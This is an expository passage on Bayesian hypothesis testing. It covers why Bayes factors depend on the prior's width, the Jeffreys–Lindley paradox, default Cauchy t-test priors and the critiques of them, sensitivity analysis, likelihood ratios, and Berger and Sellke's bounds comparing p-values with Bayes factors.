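The knowledge in a prior can come from someone other than the analyst. A statistician who had never studied births could have corrected the sex-ratio analysis by asking a demographer or looking up published birth records. Such knowledge helps most when data are few or noisy, as in trials of rare diseases, and when the prior's width reflects how wrong its source tends to be. An analyst without subject expertise can estimate that error with calibration questions, but only if someone can judge that they resemble the real question. Someone also has to decide which past trials are relevant, or whether a language model has interpreted a coefficient correctly.

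Automatic checks are a weak substitute for this judgement when data are scarce. Zou and Liu tried a rule that accepted a language model's prior only if its centre was at least as close to a preliminary estimate from the data as zero was. In an air-quality problem with 20 observations, the rule accepted the prior every time, even though predictions were 17.5% worse with it than with the best default.

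## Why does a vague prior upset a Bayes factor when it hardly changes an estimate?

A wide prior does little harm when the laboratory only wants to estimate its mean. Normal priors centred on 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 10 both lead to an estimate of 0.20, plus or minus 0.10. If the laboratory instead tests whether the mean is exactly 0, the narrower prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.4 in favour of the null and the wider one gives 13.5. On Jeffreys's scale, widening the prior changes the evidence for the null from "not worth more than a bare mention" to strong, even though the 100 readings are the same.

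### Averaging over predictions

The difference comes from the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over every value that a hypothesis allows. *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2015) explains this with buttered toast. Suppose that 50 slices fall on the floor and 30 land butter side down. If both sides are equally likely, the probability of that result is 0.042. One colleague believes that toast tends to land butter side down, and averaging over the biases this colleague finds plausible gives a probability of 0.066. For a second colleague, who expects the opposite bias, the probability is 0.007. A third colleague thinks the toast is biased but won't say which way, so the probability under that hypothesis is the average of the first two colleagues' figures, 0.037. The third hypothesis predicted the result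 slightly worse than fair toast did, even though it includes all the values that gave the first colleague the highest probability.

In the running example, let the prior under H1 be normal with mean 0 and variance τ². H1 then predicts that the average of n readings will come from a normal distribution with variance τ² + 1/n, while H0 predicts a variance of only 1/n. Dividing H0's density at the observed average by H1's gives

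BF01 = √(1 + nτ²) · exp[ −(z²/2) · nτ²/(1 + nτ²) ]

The square root is H1's penalty for spreading its predictions, and the exponential shrinks as the null fits worse. With n = 100 and z = 2.0, the results are:

| Prior standard deviation τ | Share of the prior between 0 and 0.4 | BF01 | Posterior mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.45 | 0.16 ± 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 22% | 1.0 | 0.20 ± 0.10 |
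| 1 | 16% | 1.4 | 0.20 ± 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 13.5 | 0.20 ± 0.10 |

Values of θ between 0 and 0.4 are within two standard errors of the observed average, so the observed average is fairly probable under them. Widening the prior from 1 to 10 cuts the prior probability of these values to about a tenth, and the marginal likelihood falls with it. The estimate hardly changes because both priors are nearly flat between 0 and 0.4 and differ there only in height. Bayes' theorem removes that difference when it divides by the marginal likelihood to make the posterior total 1. The Bayes factor uses the marginal likelihood itself, so the difference in height still affects it.

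More data do not remove the gap between the two Bayes factors. If 400 readings also averaged 0.2, z would be 4, and the Bayes factor in favour of an effect would be 146 with τ = 1 and 15 with τ = 10. Both now favour an effect, but they still differ by a factor of about ten. Physicists call the penalty for a vague prior an Ockham factor, and *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) warns that it can play a large and potentially arbitrary role even when the Bayes factor favours H1.

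### Evidence as successful prediction

Morey and colleagues think this is how a measure of evidence should behave. They define evidence as the change that data make to our beliefs about hypotheses, and argue that data support a hypothesis only if it predicted them better than its rivals did. The Bayes factor measures this change directly, since it is the number by which the data multiply the odds. On this view, we cannot measure the evidence for "the mean is not 0" without saying which other values are plausible, because the statement alone predicts nothing.

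Morey and colleagues imagine two teams that compare the working memory of men and women. Team A's prior puts most weight on small differences, and Team B's on moderate ones. If the observed difference is 0.2 standard deviations, Team A gets a Bayes factor of 3.0 in favour of no difference and Team B gets 4.0. Morey and colleagues see no contradiction, because the teams "asked slightly different statistical questions", much as two laboratories might use different experimental methods.

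A Bayes factor comes out the same whether the analyst uses the data all at once or in batches, and *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, attributes this to the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior. Suppose that the laboratory analyses its readings in two batches of 50, that each batch averages 0.2, and that τ = 1. The first batch gives a BF01 of 2.7, in favour of the null. For the second batch, the prior under H1 is the posterior from the first. It is centred near 0.2, so H1 now makes a sharp and accurate prediction. The second batch gives a BF01 of 0.52, against the null, and the product of the two is 1.4, the same as for all 100 readings together. A measure that ignored the prior would have to give the two identical batches the same value, even though the first had changed H1's prediction for the second.

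### The relative belief ratio

A rival Bayesian measure is the relative belief ratio, the posterior probability of a hypothesis divided by its prior probability. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. For a single value of a continuous parameter, the analyst divides the posterior density at that value by the prior density, without having to put half the prior probability on 0. With τ = 10, the posterior density at 0 is 0.54 and the prior density is 0.04, so the ratio is 13.5, the same as BF01. The two measures always agree in this way when there are no nuisance parameters, so the relative belief ratio is just as sensitive to the prior's width.

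Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, accept this but deny that the size of the ratio shows how strong the evidence is. They measure strength separately, by the posterior probability that the true value has a ratio no higher than the one at 0. In the running example, the values below 0 or above 0.4 meet this condition, and their posterior probability is just under 5%. The wide prior therefore gives only very weak evidence for the null. Their warning about the size of the ratio is sensible, but their measure of strength nearly equals the p-value of 0.046, so it is unclear how much the ratio adds.

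Al-Labadi and colleagues also give a legal example. If 1,000 people in a population of a million share a trait found at a crime scene, finding it in a randomly chosen person gives a Bayes factor of 1,001 in favour of guilt, but the probability of guilt is only 1 in 1,000. A defender of the Bayes factor can answer that the prior odds, 999,999 to 1 against guilt, explain the low probability.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

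The formula for BF01 contains n and τ² only as the product nτ², so taking 100 times as many readings has the same effect as making the prior ten times as wide, if z stays fixed. When nτ² is large,

BF01 ≈ τ√n · exp(−z²/2)

With z = 2.0 and τ = 1, the p-value is always 0.046, but BF01 rises from 1.4 with 100 readings to 13.5 with 10,000 and 135 with a million. A z of 1.96 is just enough to reject the null at the 5% level. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, calculates that with this z and even prior odds, 16,818 readings give the null a posterior probability of 95%.

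This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The British statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957, but Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it to Jeffreys's first paper on tests in 1935 and show that it was central to his method. Jeffreys thought any reasonable measure of evidence would behave this way. For example, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses are better evidence for a fair coin than 5 heads in 10. If a good fit counts for more in a larger sample, it can also take a deviation of more standard errors to count against the null. With τ = 1, the value of z at which the Bayes factor is neutral rises from 2.2 with 100 readings to 3.0 with 10,000 and 3.7 with a million.

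I. J. Good made the same point without using a prior. Suppose a sceptic claims that a coin lands heads with probability 0.57, and 16,700 tosses give 8,517 heads. The two-sided p-value against a fair coin is just below 0.01. But the proportion of heads is 0.51, much closer to 0.50 than to 0.57, and the data are more than 10^51 times as probable under a fair coin as under the sceptic's hypothesis. As the sample grows, a result with a p-value of 0.01 favours a smaller range of alternatives over the null.

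Robert doubts that the paradox arises in a real series of experiments, because z would not stay fixed as data accumulate. It would keep varying around 0 if the null were true and grow roughly in proportion to √n if the null were false, in which case both BF01 and the p-value would go to zero. Frequentists can also reduce the conflict by lowering the significance level in larger samples, though Robert complains that their theory does not specify how fast to lower it. These replies resolve the apparent contradiction, but they do not help a researcher who must interpret a single large study with z = 2.

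Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox requires only that the null's prior be more concentrated near zero than the alternative's, although some Bayesians have blamed it on the assumption that an effect can be exactly zero. Suppose both priors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the null and 1 for the alternative. If z stays at 2.0 while n grows, the Bayes factor in favour of the null approaches 100, rather than increasing without limit as it does when the null is exactly zero.

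Another way to avoid the paradox is to make the prior narrower as the sample grows. Maurice Bartlett suggested this in 1957, reasoning that researchers plan large studies when they expect small effects. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) gets a similar result with priors that represent complete indifference to the sample size, and the paradox disappears. But if, for instance, nτ² stays at 4, BF01 can never exceed √5, or about 2.2, even if the readings average exactly 0. Wagenmakers and Ly consider this the main objection, since no amount of data could then provide convincing support for a null hypothesis.

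### Improper priors on the tested parameter

The flat prior over the whole line gave good estimates and exact coverage in the running example, but it gives no usable Bayes factor. An improper prior has an infinite total, so nothing fixes its height. Call the height c. The posterior does not depend on c, because rescaling removes it. The marginal likelihood under H1 is

p(data | H1) = ∫ p(data | θ) · c dθ = c · ∫ p(data | θ) dθ

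and the marginal likelihood under H0 does not contain c at all. For the observed average of 0.2, BF01 works out as 0.54/c. Setting c to 1 gives mild evidence for an effect, setting it to 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 54 for the null, and neither choice is more correct than the other.

Treating the flat prior as the limit of proper ones does not help. A uniform prior over a range of length m, centred on 0 and much wider than the standard error, has a height of 1/m, so BF01 is about 0.54m and grows without limit as the range widens. Bartlett called infinite support for the null a "silly answer". Jeffreys had pointed out in 1935 that without a limit on the range, no number of observations could establish a difference. He later argued that anyone who suggests a parameter might be zero must already presume that it is fairly small. A test needs at least some modest subject knowledge of this kind.

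An improper prior on a nuisance parameter causes less trouble if the parameter appears in both hypotheses, because the same constant then cancels. Jeffreys relied on this for an unknown standard deviation. Robert (2015), in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, questions whether such a parameter is really the same in both hypotheses. For example, a regression coefficient usually changes when another variable enters the model, even if its symbol stays the same.

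### When the verdict reverses

An analyst who avoids improper priors still has to choose a width. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, examines how BF01 changes with k = nτ² when the data stay fixed. At k = 0 the two hypotheses are identical and BF01 is 1. If z is beyond 1 in either direction, BF01 first falls as k increases, reaches its lowest point at k = z² − 1, and then rises without limit. It must therefore cross 1 again exactly once. Setting the formula equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the flip point k*:

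(1 + k*) ln(1 + k*) = z² k*

The Bayes factor favours an effect if the prior is narrower than the flip point, and the null if it is wider. In the running example k* is 49.4, so the Bayes factor favours the null once τ exceeds 0.70. If z lies between −1 and 1, it favours the null for every prior of this form.

The flip point rises quickly with z. With 100 readings, it is at τ = 2.3 for z = 2.5 and at τ = 9.0 for z = 3. Hardly anyone would expect typical effects nine times as large as the spread of single readings, so at z = 3 the reversal has little practical importance in a sample of this size. Larger samples lower the flip point back into the plausible range. Lovric gives the example of a clinical trial with n = 5,000 and z = 1.96, where the average effect is 0.028 standard deviations and the flip point is at τ = 0.09.

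| Prior standard deviation τ, for n = 5,000 and z = 1.96 | BF01 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.71 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 20.7 |

Lovric calls this a 33-fold swing across "scientifically defensible" priors, but that description is too generous to the widest one. With τ = 2, half the prior probability is on effects larger than 1.35 standard deviations, while the six psychologists whose priors Stefan and colleagues collected expected typical effects of 0.1 to 0.6. At the other end, a prior with τ = 0.05 may be reasonable for a trial that enrolled 5,000 people to find a small effect. Its Bayes factor is only 1.6 to 1 in favour of an effect, which hardly contradicts someone who finds the data inconclusive but conflicts more seriously with 7.3 or 10.4 to 1 for the null.

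Lovric proves the result for a normal prior and a known standard deviation. The usual default prior is a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, but numerical checks in the paper show similar reversals with it. Statisticians already knew that Bayes factors depend on the prior's width, and Lovric's main contribution is an exact equation for where the evidence changes direction.

### Part of the hypothesis or a defect of the measure?

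Defenders of the Bayes factor treat the prior as part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes what is being tested. The psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel argued this in *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010), which calls sensitivity to the prior an attractive feature. A parameter in a psychological model often stands for something that theory already describes, such as how fast people forget. Researchers can then use the prior to specify which values the theory allows, and a test that ignored the prior would ignore part of the theory. Wagenmakers and Ly defend the penalty for a wide prior as a correction for selection. The best-fitting value will always predict the data at least as well as the null, so a fair comparison has to account for the analyst having picked that value after seeing the data.

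This defence requires that someone holds the hypothesis. It works for a theory of memory with definite predictions. It is much weaker when two researchers both want to know whether a drug has any effect but use different prior widths in their software, since neither meant to ask a different question. Morey and colleagues concede that a Bayes factor is "useless" if nobody has considered whether the hypotheses are meaningful. Defenders must also stop describing the Bayes factor as a summary of the data alone.

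Robert and Lovric think this dependence on the prior makes the Bayes factor unsuitable as a standard measure of evidence. Robert says the scale of the usual default prior involves "arbitrariness to a rather high degree". Andrew Gelman objects on practical grounds that weakly informative priors set only the rough size of a parameter. That is enough for estimation, but a Bayes factor also depends on details of those priors that nobody chose with care. Lovric adds that everyone who tests the same null on the same data gets the same p-value, even if they disagree about what it means, though this holds only if they first agree on matters such as whether the test is one-sided, as the dispute over Bem's precognition experiments showed.

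These critics have to accept that a measure cannot support a null hypothesis over an alternative without specifying what the alternative predicts. A p-value doesn't require this, but a large p-value is not evidence that the null is true. Robert himself writes that someone who is completely undecided about the alternative "could and should not choose this alternative". He proposes treating each observation as coming from the null model with probability α and from the alternative with probability 1 − α, and then estimating α. This permits improper priors on parameters that the two models share, but α also needs a prior, and the analyst still has to decide how close to 0 or 1 α must be to choose between the models.

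## Can a default Bayes factor do without expert judgement?

Statistical software can compute a Bayes factor for a t-test, the standard test of a mean when the spread is unknown, without the researcher specifying a prior. It uses a default prior that Harold Jeffreys designed and psychologists revived in 2009. A default prior must be proper, and it cannot be so wide that the Bayes factor supports the null almost automatically. Jeffreys looked for one by considering how a Bayes factor should behave in extreme cases where the answer seems obvious.

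### What a default prior for testing has to do

The running example assumed a known standard deviation, but laboratories usually have to estimate it. Jeffreys therefore put the prior on the effect size, δ = θ/σ, which is the true mean divided by the standard deviation of a single reading. Effect sizes have no units, so the same prior can be used whether the data are in degrees or dollars.

One extreme case is a single reading. If the laboratory takes one reading and gets 5, the true mean may be near 5, or it may be 0 with a spread of about 5. One reading can't help to decide between these, so the Bayes factor should be exactly 1. Suppose both hypotheses give σ a prior proportional to 1/σ. Averaging the likelihood of a positive reading x over σ then gives, apart from a constant that both hypotheses share,

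p(x | δ) = Φ(δ)/x

Under the null, δ is 0 and the marginal likelihood is 1/(2x). Under the alternative, Φ(δ) averages 1/2 for any prior on δ that is symmetric around zero, so the marginal likelihood is the same.

At the other extreme, when several readings agree perfectly on a value other than zero, the null looks untenable, and Jeffreys wanted the Bayes factor against it to be infinite. A normal prior on δ with a standard deviation of 1 prevents this. With three readings, it limits BF10 to 4, however closely they agree. A Cauchy prior has heavier tails, which remove the limit for any sample of two or more. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys arrived at the Cauchy prior.

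Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection*, turned these and later ideas into a formal list of criteria. For example, the posterior probability of the true model should approach 1 as data accumulate, and a change of units should not affect the answer. Their most crucial criterion is that priors for models of different sizes match, so that the smallest usable samples favour neither model. A prior scale that is wrong by a factor of 2 matters little with one parameter, but with 50 parameters it makes the Bayes factor wrong by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

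Jeffreys's two requirements leave the width of the prior open. A Cauchy prior centred on zero meets both whether half its probability lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero or within 10. Bayarri and colleagues' list excludes arbitrarily vague priors, but somebody still has to choose the width.

### The default t-test

Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues made Jeffreys's test practical in 2009. Under the null, δ is 0. Under the alternative, it has a Cauchy prior with scale r:

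π(δ) = 1 / [πr(1 + δ²/r²)]

where the π on the right is the number 3.14. Half of this prior lies between −r and r. Both hypotheses give the spread the prior 1/σ. Jeffreys had used r = 1, but *baymedr* (2019), a paper on software for medical trials, reports that the standard is now r = 1/√2, or about 0.707, in the popular programs BayesFactor, JASP and jamovi. If we keep σ at its known value of 1 in the running example, BF01 is 1.8 with the old default and 1.3 with the new one. Both slightly favour the null. A scale of 0.2 gives 0.63, which slightly favours an effect.

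The prior 1/σ is improper, but σ appears in both hypotheses, so the prior's arbitrary constant cancels. Bayarri and colleagues don't find this argument very compelling by itself. They prefer the argument that 1/σ makes the two hypotheses match exactly on the smallest sample, as with the single reading of 5. They also prove that proper priors approaching 1/σ give Bayes factors that approach the same value. There was no such limit when the flat prior was on the tested mean itself. According to *Safe Testing* (2019), the test also keeps its long-run error control with the improper prior.

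### Taking the width from the data

Other default methods set the prior's width from the sample. A unit-information prior contains as much information as one observation. In the running example, it is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so BF01 is 1.4. The analyst must decide what counts as one observation. If the laboratory averaged its readings in pairs and recorded 50 averages, the same rule would give a prior standard deviation of 0.71 and a Bayes factor of 1.0.

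Intrinsic Bayes factors, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced in 1996, start with an improper prior and use a small part of the data to make it proper. Here one reading is enough to turn the flat prior on the mean into a normal distribution centred on that reading, and the Bayes factor is then calculated from the other 99. The result depends heavily on which reading is chosen. A reading of 0 gives a BF01 of 1.4 and a reading of 2 gives 10, so the method averages over all the possible choices. If the readings scatter as expected, averaging BF10 gives about 0.52, or 1.9 to 1 in favour of the null, which is what a normal prior with variance 2 would give.

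Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, from 1995, avoids picking readings by using a fraction b of the information in the whole sample. It raises the likelihood to the power b to make the flat prior proper, and tests with the rest:

BF01 = exp[−(1 − b)z²/2] / √b

With b = 1/100, the equivalent of one reading, BF01 is again 1.4. With b = 1/10, it is 0.52, so the data favour an effect by almost 2 to 1.

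These methods require no knowledge of the subject, but using them with the smallest possible training sample means assuming that plausible effects are about as large as the standard deviation of single observations. That would be absurd for the study of attractive parents, because the sex of a single child, counted as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, a hundred times the largest plausible difference in the proportion of girls.

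### Does the default fit real effects?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected that the original scale of 1 does not match the effects that psychologists observe. Half of that prior lies beyond one standard deviation, which for IQ would be 15 points. Replication Index's *Subjective Priors*, a post on Schimmack's blog, cites a median effect of about 0.4 standard deviations from a review of a hundred years of social psychology, and shows how Cauchy priors divide their probability:

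| Size of effect, in standard deviations | Scale 1 | Scale 0.707 | Scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 13% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 17% | 22% | 26% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13% | 15% | 9% |
| Above 0.8 | 57% | 46% | 16% |

Replication Index's *Wagenmakers’ Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* calculates what a prior scale of 1 would imply for experiments with 80 participants in two groups. If the prior described all real effects, 69% of tests of real effects would be significant. If, in addition, half of all significant results replicated, the null hypothesis would have to be true in 92% of the tests that psychologists run. This argument assumes that the prior describes the actual distribution of effects in psychology, which the prior's defenders never claimed, and that half of significant results replicate.

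The results of single studies are a better reason for concern. Schimmack simulated such an experiment with a medium-sized true effect of 0.5. In 21% of the simulations, the Bayes factor favoured the null by more than 3 to 1, which many researchers treat as support for the null. Computing the Bayes factor for 40 people in each group gives a lower rate of about 15%, and the newer scale of 0.707 reduces it further to about 9%. The Bayes factors are correct for the alternative the researcher specified, but a reader who sees only "the data support the null" would be misled.

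Schimmack would replace the default with a normal prior whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.4. In the running example, this gives a Bayes factor of 1.6 to 1 in favour of an effect. The prior is informative because choosing it requires knowing the field and the expected direction of the effect.

### Rejecting a theory that allowed the result

Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, made a related complaint in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (2015), a post on the blog Data Colada. He denies that the default test gives reasonable answers in realistic circumstances. The papers that introduced the test allow other priors, but he says that most researchers leave the default unchanged. Bem's precognition experiments show how the prior can affect results from small samples. Replication Index's *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their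 Data* considers samples the size of Bem's, 50 to 150 people, and a prior on effect size with a scale of 1. It calculates that an observed effect of 0.2 could never produce a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of an effect, while an observed effect of exactly zero could produce a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the null.

Simonsohn (2019), in *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, gives an example with a hand-picked prior. Milton, an economist, predicts that a $4 rise in the minimum wage will raise unemployment by between 1% and 10%. Unemployment rises by 1%, and a colleague reports that the Bayes factor supports no effect. Suppose the prior spreads Milton's prediction evenly over the range and the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points. The estimate is two standard errors from zero, but the Bayes factor is 1.9 in favour of the null because the prior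 gives most of the probability to increases much larger than 1%. If Milton had predicted an increase of 1% to 2%, the same data would have favoured his theory by 4.4 to 1.

The conflict is real but easy to exaggerate. With a standard error of a third of a point, the data would favour even the wide prediction by about 4 to 1. In Simonsohn's first version, Milton predicted 1% to 6% and observed 1.5%. Simonsohn changed it after the psychologist Zoltan Dienes pointed out that a sensible Bayes factor would lean towards Milton. Another of Simonsohn's examples is even weaker. A researcher tests whether arbitrary numbers influence people's guesses about the lengths of rivers, and expects an effect of about 0.8 because earlier studies of door heights found an effect that size. The observed effect is 0.24, with a p-value below 0.0001, and Simonsohn writes that the Bayesian analysis accepts the null.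 That could happen only if the prior were centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation below about 0.14. The default test with a scale of 0.707 would favour an effect by at least 120 to 1.

Simonsohn also points out that the default prior allows every possible effect, so the alternative allows the observed value even when the Bayes factor favours the null. This is true, but a result gives little support to a hypothesis that allows every result. It matters more in practice that a Bayes factor for the null rejects only the alternative used in the calculation, which in the river example would be the idea that rivers are like doors.

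### The defenders' replies

Richard Morey, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Rouder defend the default as a prior for public argument. In a passage quoted in R-bloggers' *On making a Bayesian omelet*, they say a personal prior has limited use in a scientific discussion, and propose a "consensus prior" that approximates the view of "a reasonable, but somewhat-removed researcher". Others are free to use their own priors. This is a sensible aim, but it requires knowing what reasonable researchers in the field expect.

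The three also reject a single default. They recommend a family of Cauchy priors with scales between 0.2 and 1, and call 0.707 "perfectly reasonable in most contexts". In their example, when the observed effect is zero, the evidence for the null ranges from 5:1 to 10:1 across these scales. Replication Index complains that they give little help with choosing a scale and that every prior in the family is centred on zero, a value no proponent of an effect expects. Rouder replied in the comments that the paper had argued for subjectivity and had not advocated Jeffreys's approach. If so, the default is a starting point for judgement, but the software makes it easy to use the default without considering whether it suits the problem.

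### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst can avoid depending on a single scale by computing the Bayes factor for many of them. In the running example, BF01 rises from 0.63 to 1.8 as r goes from 0.2 to 1. All of these values are "not worth more than a bare mention", so the analyst can conclude that the evidence is weak without choosing an exact scale.

For complex models the usual method is slow, because the computer has to fit the model again for every scale. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, found a way to get the whole curve from one additional fit. They treat r as another unknown and give it a uniform prior over the range of interest. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of each r is then proportional to the marginal likelihood that the alternative would have with that scale. After calculating one Bayes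 factor at a reference scale r₀ in the ordinary way, they get all the others from

BF10(r) = BF10(r₀) × p(r | data) / p(r₀ | data)

They applied this to an experiment in which 53 people held a smile and 57 held a pout while rating how funny something was. The data favoured no difference for every scale up to 2.

Bartoš and colleagues also combined nine of Bem's experiments in a meta-analysis. The Bayes factor for precognition was above 100 for nearly every prior width, but it was close to or below 1 for all widths when they allowed for selective publication. A researcher who varied only the prior's width would have called the first result robust, although it depended on a separate judgement about unpublished studies.

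A sensitivity analysis removes the need for a precise prior when the Bayes factor favours the same hypothesis at every prior width tested. If the favoured hypothesis changes with the width, someone has to decide which widths are plausible. This change must occur for any result more than one standard error from zero if the range of widths is broad enough.

### Bayes factor functions

Valen Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers report the Bayes factor as a function of the effect size that the alternative predicts. In *On Bayes factor functions*, Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) build each alternative from an inverse-moment prior, which peaks at a chosen effect size ω and at −ω and has no density at zero. The Cauchy prior peaks at zero, which makes the alternative hard to distinguish from the null. When the null is true, the evidence for it grows roughly as √n with a Cauchy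 prior but exponentially in √n with an inverse-moment prior.

In one of their examples, 100 observations give z = 1. With a broad version of the prior, the data favour the null by more than 20 to 1 over any alternative with ω above 0.32, and by about 150 to 1 or more for ω above 0.50. A reader can therefore see which effects the data count against and which remain open. A Cauchy prior would need a scale of about 2.6 standard deviations to favour the null by 20 to 1.

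The humps still need a width, which a shape parameter ν controls. Datta and colleagues recommend ν = 9, because a prior centred on 0.5 then has about 90% of its probability on effects between 0.2 and 0.8, the conventional values for small and large effects in the social sciences. They also discuss ν = 1, the broad version, as a more conservative choice. In the running example the two choices give:

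| Effect size ω at the centre of the humps | ν = 1 | ν = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 to 1 for an effect | 3.2 to 1 for an effect |
| 0.5 | 7.2 to 1 for the null | 8.1 to 1 for the null |

The function replaces the question "how wide should the prior be?" with "what size of effect does the theory predict?", which many researchers can answer more easily. But a researcher who looks at the curve and quotes only its highest point has chosen the hypothesis after seeing the data.

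### Bounds over many priors

A more cautious approach is to find the strongest evidence that any prior in a class could produce. In the running example, no prior can give a BF10 above 7.4, the likelihood ratio for a true mean of exactly 0.2. If the prior must be normal and centred on zero, the maximum is 2.2. So anyone who accepts such normal priors can agree, without choosing a width, that z = 2 is weak evidence for an effect.

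The bound limits only the evidence against the null hypothesis, since BF01, which measures the evidence for it, grows without limit as the prior widens. The maximum also depends on the class of priors, and more than triples when all priors are allowed instead of only centred normal ones.

### Leaving the prior to the reader

Likelihoodists, such as the statistician Richard Royall, would stop before choosing any prior. They hold that the evidence for one value of a parameter over another is the ratio of their likelihoods, and that what to believe is a separate question. In the running example, the likelihood of each value θ relative to zero is

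exp(20θ − 50θ²)

The likelihood of the data at a given mean, divided by their likelihood at a mean of zero, is 4.5 for a mean of 0.1 and 0.08 for a mean of 0.5, so the data favour zero over 0.5 by about 12 to 1. A researcher can publish a curve of this ratio for all values of the mean, and readers can average it, weighted by their own prior, to get a Bayes factor.

Yudkowsky argues for this practice in the dialogue *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*. In his example, a coin lands heads five times and then tails. The probability of this sequence is 6.7% if the chance of heads is 5/6 and 1.6% if the coin is fair, a ratio of 4.3. The Bayesian in the dialogue wants papers to report such ratios and the raw data but never posteriors, because no experimenter can know all the other relevant evidence. Ratios from independent experiments are also easy to combine by multiplication.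 If one experiment favours hypothesis A over B by 4 to 1 and another by 9 to 1, together they favour A by 36 to 1. Data Colada recommends a similar chart and uses it to re-examine a study of pointing errors that had reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 for the null.

The curve was simple to draw because the running example has one unknown. If the spread, σ, is also unknown, the likelihood depends on both θ and σ, and drawing a curve for θ alone requires removing σ. One option is to use the best-fitting σ for each θ. This works well with 100 readings and one spread, but it can fail badly with many nuisance parameters. In the earlier example of a laboratory that weighs each of many objects twice, using the best-fitting weight for every object gives a likelihood curve for the balance's error variance that peaks near half the true value. Averaging over each weight with a flat prior corrects the error,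 but it requires a prior again.

A more basic problem is that the curve gives a likelihood for each value of the mean but not for a composite hypothesis such as "the mean is not 0". Calculating that likelihood still requires weights for the values the hypothesis allows.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing*, face this problem in case studies of political events. Suppose that 9 of 12 pieces of evidence favour a researcher's explanation over a rival. The researcher's hypothesis is that more than half of all the evidence anyone could collect would favour that explanation, and the rival hypothesis is that at most half would. López and colleagues give equal weight to every proportion the researcher's hypothesis allows. With the same likelihood curve, the Bayes factor in favour of the researcher's hypothesis is 21 if the rival's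 proportions are also weighted equally, but 2.7 if all the rival's weight is on one half, the proportion it allows that best fits the evidence.

A reader who wants to know from a drug trial's curve whether the drug works has to supply such weights. The Bayesian in Yudkowsky's dialogue expects readers to use "reasonable-sounding ignorance priors" or penalties for complexity. An expert reader may choose better weights than the experimenter would have, but a reader who knows little about the subject has the same difficulty as an analyst choosing a default.

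## Do p-values overstate the evidence against a hypothesis?

The running example has a p-value of 0.046, which most researchers would report as a significant effect. But with a prior standard deviation of 1 under H1, its Bayes factor is 1.4 in favour of no effect. Many Bayesians conclude from such cases that p-values overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that standard tests often reject a null hypothesis when the evidence, to a Bayesian, strikingly supports it. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (1987), Berger and Sellke measured how large this disagreement can be.

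### Rejecting a null that is probably true

Berger and Sellke begin with even prior odds and a normal prior under H1 whose standard deviation equals that of a single reading, so τ = 1 in the running example. The posterior probability of the null is then BF01/(1 + BF01). It depends on the number of readings as well as the p-value:

| p-value | 10 readings | 50 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
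|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

With 50 readings and p = 0.05, a researcher would reject a hypothesis that the data have made slightly more probable. With 1,000 readings and the same p-value, the rejected hypothesis has a probability of 0.82.

A defender of p-values can fairly blame the prior for the highest figures. The rise along each row is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and it depends on the prior staying wide while the estimate shrinks. With 1,000 readings, p = 0.05 corresponds to an average of only 0.06. Reducing the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 then lowers the null's probability from 0.82 to 0.37.

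### The most that any prior can give

To avoid depending on one prior, Berger and Sellke also calculated the largest BF10 that any prior in a class could produce:

| Priors allowed under H1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prior at all | 6.8 | 28 | 224 |
| Symmetric around zero | 3.4 | 14 | 113 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak at zero | 2.4 | 8.2 | 55 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 | 41 |

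These limits do not depend on the sample size. Berger and Sellke consider the symmetric, single-peaked priors a reasonable definition of "objective", because other priors favour particular alternatives. With even prior odds, the null's posterior probability under these priors is at least 0.29. With a symmetric prior, an analyst could lower it to 0.05 only by giving the null a prior probability of just 0.15 and choosing the prior that most favours an effect.

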